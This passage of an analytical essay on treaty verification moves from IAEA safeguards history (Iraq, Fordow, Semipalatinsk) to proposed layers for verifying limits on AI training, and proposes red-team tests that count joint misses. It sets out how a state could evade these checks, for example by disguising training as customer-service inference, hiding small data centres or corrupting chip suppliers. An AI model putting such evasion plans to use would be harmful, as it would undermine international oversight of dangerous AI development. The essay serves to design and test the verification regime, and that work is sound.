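The IAEA started a reform called Programme 93+2 at the end of 1993. Some of its measures needed no further legal authority. For example, inspectors began wiping surfaces at declared sites for microscopic traces of nuclear material, which can reveal secret enrichment that accounts of declared material would miss. Other measures required a new agreement and, according to PNNL, led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that adopt it must provide more information and allow inspectors into more places.

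These changes added diversity that the old system had lacked, because surface samples and wider access do not rely on the same declarations as the accounts. According to the IAEA's bulletin, Iraq would have had less freedom to deceive inspectors with such authority. That may be true, but Iraq would also have planned differently, and a state that intends to cheat can refuse the Protocol because it is voluntary.

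### Fordow

Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from late 2003 until early 2006. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA in a brief letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been secretly building the plant for years inside a mountain near Qom. The plant, called Fordow, had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. American officials believed Iran had written the letter because it had learned that they knew about the plant.

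Iran said it had done nothing wrong, because it did not have to report a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA replied that in 2003 Iran had accepted a stricter rule, which required it to report the decision to build.

Intelligence agencies found the plant at Fordow, which inspectors had missed. It contained no nuclear material in 2009, so the material accounts showed nothing missing, and surface samples from other sites could not have revealed it. Only a layer of verification that did not depend on access to declared sites could find it. Inspectors went there in October 2009 and confirmed what it was. The agencies have published little about how they found it, so outsiders can't tell how many separate sources they had.

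Fordow is weaker evidence for diversity than it first appears, because the same kind of source had failed in Iraq. One difference is that the agencies already had reason to look at Iran. An Iranian opposition group had publicly revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and foreign governments had watched the country closely since then. A separate mechanism allowed the agencies to find Fordow, but they also had to point it at the right country and consider that Iran might have a second hidden plant.

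One-out-of-N detection also requires the owner of each layer to pass on its alarms. In this case, the three governments said they had known about the plant for some time before they told the IAEA. They may have had good reasons, such as protecting informants or waiting for stronger evidence. During that time, the verification regime as a whole behaved as if it had missed the violation.

Intelligence agencies can also raise false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion, American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors there reported that they had found no evidence of this, and they were right. Treating any single alarm as proof would have led to the wrong conclusion. An alarm from one layer is better used as a reason to investigate with another, as happened at Fordow.

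### The missing cases

The historical record contains only cases that somebody exposed, often by means outside any inspection system. SIPRI (2023), a participant's account of three disarmament campaigns, describes how South Africa built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and revealed them in 1993. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after dismantling the devices, so they did not violate the treaty. If the government had said nothing, the programme might still be a matter of rumour. Outsiders had come close to proof in 1977, when the Soviet Union warned the United States of apparent test preparations in the Kalahari desert that American intelligence had missed.

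Between 1961 and 1989 the Soviet Union carried out 340 underground nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Western seismologists documented most of them at the time from distant signals. After the Soviet Union broke up, archives from stations closer to the site revealed 26 tests that the seismologists had not recognised, most of them smaller than a kiloton. The Soviet Union was not hiding these tests to evade a ban, but they give a rare count of what one verification layer missed. The count was possible only because another layer had kept records that somebody could check later.

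When two layers have both searched, their results give an estimate of how many cases both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count wild animals. Suppose one layer finds six violations and another finds four, three of which the first layer also found. The second layer has found half of the first layer's cases. If it finds half of all cases, there were eight in total. The two layers together found seven, so they missed one.

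This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose that another ten violations used plans that neither layer could detect. The inspectors would still find the same seven cases and estimate a total of eight, when the true number was eighteen.

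## The layers proposed for AI agreements

No treaty that restricts AI training is in force, so there are designs to study but no record of violations. Baker and colleagues organised their design around layers and intended it to work against states determined to hide a violation. It covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months.

### What each layer observes

The on-chip layer relies on security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot makes a chip run only with approved system software, which could log what the chip computes and sign the log so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. Confidential computing lets inspectors run an agreed test on encrypted data and learn the result without seeing the model.

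Two more layers use separate devices. Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between servers, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should produce. Analog sensors measure power use, temperature and similar quantities, and inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips have done. If the declared work accounts for only part of that computing, the chips were running something else. Inspectors would also rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, because a power reading can't show that a declaration is true.

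The other three layers depend largely on people. Whistleblower programmes would give employees regular contact with inspectors, reward them for reporting, and show them some of what their employer has declared. Interviewers would question staff and look for inconsistencies in their accounts. National intelligence agencies would use informants, intercepted signals and hacking, without needing the inspected state's permission.

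Each layer has to cover all four of the inspectors' subgoals, which run from checking declarations to finding hidden data centres. The personnel layers use one method for all four. The technical layers need a different mechanism for each, and the last subgoal is difficult for them because inspectors can't attach a tap to a data centre they haven't found. Baker and colleagues suggest chips or sealed servers that block forbidden work, for instance by slowing down unless inspectors regularly renew a licence. They also suggest tracking each chip from the factory to the scrapyard.

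Locked chips are not enough on their own, because inspectors must first find the factories and the older chips that have no lock. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to do this mostly with non-technical methods and satellite images, so they call the mechanism only partly redundant with the other layers. The regime therefore has fewer than six separate defences against hidden data centres.

### How independent the six are

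Baker and colleagues use "largely independent" to describe the layers' mechanisms, not their failures. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and analysed how a state might get round each mechanism, but they did not measure how often two layers miss the same violation. They mention correlation between detection probabilities in a footnote about a state that spreads small violations over several subgoals.

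They say the technical layers are not ready and will probably be circumventable until research makes substantial progress. Chips are the clearest case. A graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. Researchers have also published physical attacks on confidential computing, in which someone with access to a machine attaches extra hardware to it. Some flaws are built into the silicon, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million chips would cost 120 billion dollars.

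An agreement signed soon would therefore start with the personnel layers and whatever satellites could add. Two of those three layers rely on employees who live under the authority of the state being inspected.

### Two plans against six layers

A state could evade an agreement by reporting a training run as customer service, as in the opening example, or by using an undeclared data centre. The table lists what each layer would have to miss for a plan to succeed.

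| Layer | Training declared as customer service | Undeclared data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Logs that omit or mislabel the training | Chips that work without a licence |
| Network taps | Sampled traffic that seems to fit the declaration | Chips missing from the custody records |
| Analog sensors | Power and computing totals that seem to fit it | Chips missing from the custody records |
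| Whistleblowers | Everyone who knows stays silent | Builders, suppliers and operators stay silent |
| Interviews | Staff tell consistent stories | Nobody who knows is interviewed, or all lie well |
| National intelligence | No informant or intercept reveals the work | No informant, intercept or image reveals the site |

In the first plan, the three technical layers all check their records against the same declaration. The state can therefore write a declaration that suits the forbidden work, and shape the work to match it. How well this disguise works against all three layers depends on how tightly they constrain it together. According to Baker and colleagues, showing from tapped data that a cluster ran only the declared work is an unsolved problem. A tap on a 100-gigabyte-per-second link would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors would have to sample the data or analyse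 it as it passes.

Sensors that record the same quantity add little against this disguise. Kimpson's probe measures power from outside the chip, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses the chip's own power reports. A state that smooths its power use to look like inference weakens both, although the classifier also uses other readings. In the working paper *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that checking only totals, such as the amount of computing used in training, will not be enough. Many different workloads could produce the same total.

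Rerunning the declared work also restricts the state, which must be able to produce customer-service answers that inspectors can reproduce. Unless it finds a shortcut, it needs chip time to compute them. The sensors count that time, so the state has less left for secret training. These two checks are a good example of tailored diversity, because faking the answers for one uses up the chip time that the other measures.

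Taps at the boundary of the data centre would add another obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify* and Baker and colleagues mostly consider what happens among the chips, whereas *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every wire between a data centre and the outside world. The taps compute a short fingerprint of all the data that passes, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint. This is meant to stop the state from sending out the results of secret work over those wires. A state that had disguised a training run would still have to smuggle the finished model out, perhaps on a storage device, and a guard or a camera could catch that.

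The obvious way for a state to deceive the personnel layers is to let few people know what the chips are for. If it tells most employees that the chips do customer service, they will repeat this honestly to interviewers and have nothing to report as whistleblowers. This is harder in large projects. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They expect the number of people needed to fall as AI takes over more of the work, which would weaken all three personnel layers at once.

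Intelligence agencies have sources other than the staff, but AI may make those sources less useful. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood it with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. If that is right, the intelligence layer will increasingly rely on the same few people as the whistleblower programme. A state running the first plan would then have two main tasks instead of six: creating a convincing workload and keeping the group small and loyal.

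### Chips that nobody has counted

Under the second plan, acquiring enough chips that inspectors have not recorded is sufficient to evade most of the technical layers. These chips carry no taps or sensors, and older ones may have no lock. Iraq's undeclared plants escaped routine inspections in the same way. *Mechanisms to Verify* therefore favours tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret buildings, partly because distributed training lets several data centres act as one.

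Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked for the size at which each detection method stops working, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of NVIDIA H100 chips with the same computing power). The research organisation Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

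Other estimates come from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million would be about 300,000. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for detection. The two figures do not conflict, because they refer to different dates and stocks. They show how much computing a covert project might have, but not how likely inspectors are to find it.

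Satellites can find large data centres. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four smaller ones. Cooling equipment explains the difference. A 10-megawatt site needs towers or large chillers that look odd on a small building, while a one-megawatt site can use the same equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can mostly detect sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hides them, but cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

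A smaller site helps the state evade several detection methods at once. It is harder to pick out in power records, because the number of ordinary customers with a similar load grows into the millions. Fewer people work at the site, and fewer documents mention it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that combining independent methods further raises the probability of detection, but they do not test whether these methods are independent.

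Multiplying the average miss rates of several detection methods can greatly understate the chance that all of them fail. Suppose that satellites, power records and informants each miss a hidden site 20 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.8 per cent chance that all three miss it. But suppose one site in ten is so small that each method misses it 80 per cent of the time, while each misses the other sites about 13 per cent of the time. Each method still misses 20 per cent of sites on average, but multiplying within each group shows that all three miss 5.3 per cent of sites. A state that deliberately builds small sites would escape detection 51 per cent of the time.

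Splitting a large project across many sites gives a state more to hide. A hundred sites of 1,000 chips need more premises, deliveries and technicians than one site of 100,000, and Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and custody records to remain useful against such a network. It is unclear how much harder this makes concealment overall, because a technician at one small site may not know that the others exist.

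Unusual hiding places involve a similar trade-off. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, but only in demanding conditions. The finished site would be hard to find, though building it would require a conspicuous operation at sea, and maintenance might remain detectable. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have the necessary experience, so the state might have to hire one whose employees could reveal the project. An ordinary industrial building would be the easiest site to use, since lorries can deliver the equipment in normal shipments and staff can come and go without attracting attention. Testing inspection methods on submarine data centres would prepare inspectors for a harder and less likely plan.

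Evidence about missing chips also overlaps. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, from evidence of how they leave legitimate supply chains and from evidence of how dealers resell them. Every smuggled chip must go through both stages, so the two estimates should agree if both are accurate. But some sources cover both stages for the same chips. Where both estimates rely on the same investigation, their agreement is weaker evidence about chips that no investigator has noticed.

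### Suppliers and staff

Taps and analog sensors collect different data, but both need sealed enclosures, trusted computers to analyse the data and software to compare it with declarations. Baker and colleagues say that the same solutions may work for both, which would save money. But a flaw in a shared solution would affect every layer that uses it. The same coding agents might write the analysis software for several layers, and the experiments with such agents found that their programs often share mistakes.

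The chip designer is another common point of failure. If a designer under the state's control understates how fast a chip is, inspectors will expect the declared work to take longer than it does, and the state can use the spare time for secret work. The designer could also leave a weakness in the chip's security features. Inspectors could look for both by measuring new chips against known ones and by taking a random sample apart, layer by layer, under a microscope. Technical layers can also hinder each other. Confidential computing may encrypt the data passing between chips, which makes taps on that data useless unless the state shares the keys.

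Pairing a sensor with a whistleblower programme avoids most common-mode failures, since a miscalibrated sensor does not make an engineer less likely to report a violation. Baker and colleagues go further and argue that personnel layers can expose attacks on the technical ones, because somebody has to find a weakness in the chip, alter the design or swap the device. An interviewee with experience of chip manufacturing told them that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing design.

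Whether this helps depends on who controls those people. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) compares AI verification with industries where private companies already check their customers, as airlines do when they verify passenger lists. An airline gains nothing from hiding a passenger, but in the situation Baker and colleagues consider, the chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all be working with one government.

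Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the state has corrupted the supplier of all the technical layers, in which case they all miss the plan. Otherwise, each technical layer independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing it. A personnel layer misses it half the time.

| Layers in use | Chance that all miss the plan |
|---|---|
| Two technical layers | 6.0% |
| Three technical layers | 5.1% |
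| Two technical layers and staff who act freely | 3.0% |
| Two technical layers and staff whom the state silences whenever it has corrupted the supplier | 5.5% |

A poor personnel layer is more useful than a good third sensor from the same supplier, but only if the state's influence over the supplier does not extend to the staff. The 5 per cent reflects the inspectors' uncertainty about whether the state has corrupted the supplier, but the state knows whether it has. If the state cheats only when it has corrupted the supplier, it evades all of that supplier's layers, however many there are.

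### What a state can practise on

States are unlikely to accept monitoring devices that might also spy on them. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that both sides vet the devices, use identical ones and publish the designs. This gives a cheater everything it needs for rehearsal. The personnel layers are harder to copy, as the table shows. (The assessments are inferences from how the layers work; Baker and colleagues do not rate them this way.)

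| Layer | Can the state rehearse? | What inspectors can keep unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Yes, on its own chips | Which chips they take apart |
| Network taps | Yes, on an identical device | Which data they sample |
| Analog sensors | Yes, on an identical device | Which records they check and rerun |
| Whistleblowers | Hardly, because testing loyalty may warn staff | Who has talked |
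| Interviews | Partly, by coaching staff | Whom they question, when and about what |
| National intelligence | No, unless it learns the sources | Almost everything |

Baker and colleagues think it may be best to make some details public and keep others confidential. It is probably more useful to keep the choice of samples confidential than the design of the devices, since the state will have the devices in its own buildings. Once inspectors have interviewed a few hundred employees, the state will also know most of the questions inspectors ask.

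Random sampling works well when a violation lasts a long time. In a comment under Cankaya's post of his paper, a reader argued that a cheater who wants to avoid exposure is much easier to defend against, because sampling has to catch only one instance. Suppose a secret run lasts 30 days and inspectors check a random 1 per cent of its 720 hours. If every check succeeds, they catch the state 99.9 per cent of the time. If each check has a 10 per cent chance of success and the checks fail independently, they catch it 51 per cent of the time. But the 10 per cent may instead be the chance that the disguise doesn't work at all, as with repeated muffled nuclear tests, and then checking more hours barely helps.

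Records of accidental failures would still help in designing the layers. A pilot with honest operators could show whether the taps and sensors go out of service together during power cuts, software updates or the arrival of new chips. A state planning a violation might wait for such a period or cause one. The pilot would also show how often several layers raise false alarms on the same day, which affects how inspectors should respond to alarms. But it would give a poor estimate of how often the layers would miss the same deliberate violation, for the reasons that apply to the 27 anti-missile programs.

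### How the proposals treat determined states

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods and give examples of how a state might evade each. They recognise that no method is foolproof, but suggest that in combination the strengths of some could cover the weaknesses of others, like slices of Swiss cheese. Their examples consider one method at a time, but some evasions might work against more than one. For instance, they describe a state evading energy monitoring by putting a data centre inside a power station, and the station's waste heat might also confuse the infrared images they recommend elsewhere.

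*Mechanisms to Verify* assumes throughout that the opponents are well-resourced states. It argues that existing chips may not be secure enough against them, and it favours physical access where the technology is weak. One of the mechanisms it favours would limit what a cheater can do without adding a way to detect cheating. Inspectors would group chips into sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would carry enough text for a customer-service assistant but not enough data for the set to join a large training run efficiently.

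Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a proposal based on similar reasoning, would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory or limit which other chips the chip connects to. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues classify this with the network taps, so it would strengthen an existing layer without adding a seventh.

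*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 verification methods by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. The ranking can help in choosing what to build first, but the two best methods may not make the best pair, as Littlewood and Strigini found with intrusion detectors. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which would be a natural place to test several layers together. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. The pilot used one layer's technology, and the organisations involved were cooperating.

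Wasil and colleagues and Baker and colleagues call for red teams, groups that try to defeat a system on behalf of its owner. Wasil and colleagues describe a paper exercise. Some researchers imagine how a state would hide a violation, others propose methods to catch it, and the first group looks for ways around those methods. This would need few resources and might reveal shared gaps that somebody can think of, but it could not establish how hard it is to build a disguise that works. Baker and colleagues want leading experts to attack working prototypes after pilot programmes and before mass production. Neither proposal specifies how to count violations that get past every layer.

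### A test that counts joint misses

Such a test would need a real data centre with at least two technical layers and one personnel layer operating. The red team would have to complete a set amount of forbidden training and get the resulting model out of the building before a deadline, without any layer raising an alarm that inspectors acted on. The organisers would record what every layer did in every attempt, even after the first alarm, because otherwise they would learn which layer was quickest but not which ones overlap.

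Inspectors would set their alarm thresholds beforehand and run the layers on ordinary work for the same period. Otherwise, they could catch every attack by treating everything as suspicious. Unlike the guards in mock attacks on nuclear sites, the analysts should not know when an attack is under way.

A red-team result means little unless the report states what access, money and time the team had. Separate teams could be given different levels of access, from published designs only, to working copies of the devices, to help from a supplier, to help from the managers who assign staff. If teams with copies of the devices succeed far more often than teams without them, the layers depend heavily on secrecy. Baker and colleagues note that companies rarely pay more than 100,000 dollars even for discovering a critical hardware flaw, and a government hiding a project worth billions would spend much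 more.

The organisers would then test each team against the layers singly and together, giving it time to prepare a new plan for each arrangement. They would also test the layers on ordinary violations drawn at random from a list. Suppose the power sensor misses 20 of 100 random violations, and the sensor and taps together miss 4, a five-fold improvement. If the red team beats the sensor alone in 18 of 20 attempts and the pair in 6 of 20, the improvement against an opponent is only three-fold. These numbers are invented, but real results would directly measure how much diversity helps in each case.

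The number of attempts needed depends on the detection rate that would deter cheating, and it can be small. As calculated earlier, deterring a state that would lose three times as much as it could gain takes a detection rate above 25 per cent. If the true rate were 25 per cent, inspectors would catch three attempts out of three less than 2 per cent of the time, so three catches would be fairly strong evidence of a higher rate. For a government that valued the model at twenty times the penalty, it would take 62 catches in a row to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the detection rate was high enough to deter it. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts by one team using the same plan are close to a single attempt, so several teams working separately would be better, and the organisers should report the best team's result as well as the average.

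The personnel layers are the hardest to test fairly. Organisers could brief a group of employees to act as conspirators, offer everybody a real reward for reporting them, and vary the size of the group from five to eighty. But they can't threaten volunteers as a repressive state could, for example by imprisoning a relative, so the test would overstate how readily people talk in such a state. It might also understate how readily staff talk when they sincerely object to a dangerous project.

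Searches for hidden data centres need a separate exercise. A host government could let a red team acquire chips and conceal them somewhere in its territory, then ask custody auditors, satellite analysts and a foreign intelligence agency to search without sharing findings. Baker and colleagues assume a price of 30,000 dollars a chip, so 1,000 chips would cost about 30 million dollars, and the owner could use them afterwards. Comparing the searchers' lists would show which methods miss the same sites. The organisers would need many sites of different sizes to learn whether the methods' failures are dependent, but most of these could be cheap dummies that draw power and give off heat.

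Publishing the winning plans would show future cheaters how to evade verification. The organisers could instead release the number of successes at each level of access and keep the methods secret until inspectors had closed the gaps. But states that rely on the regime would probably demand to see the evidence.
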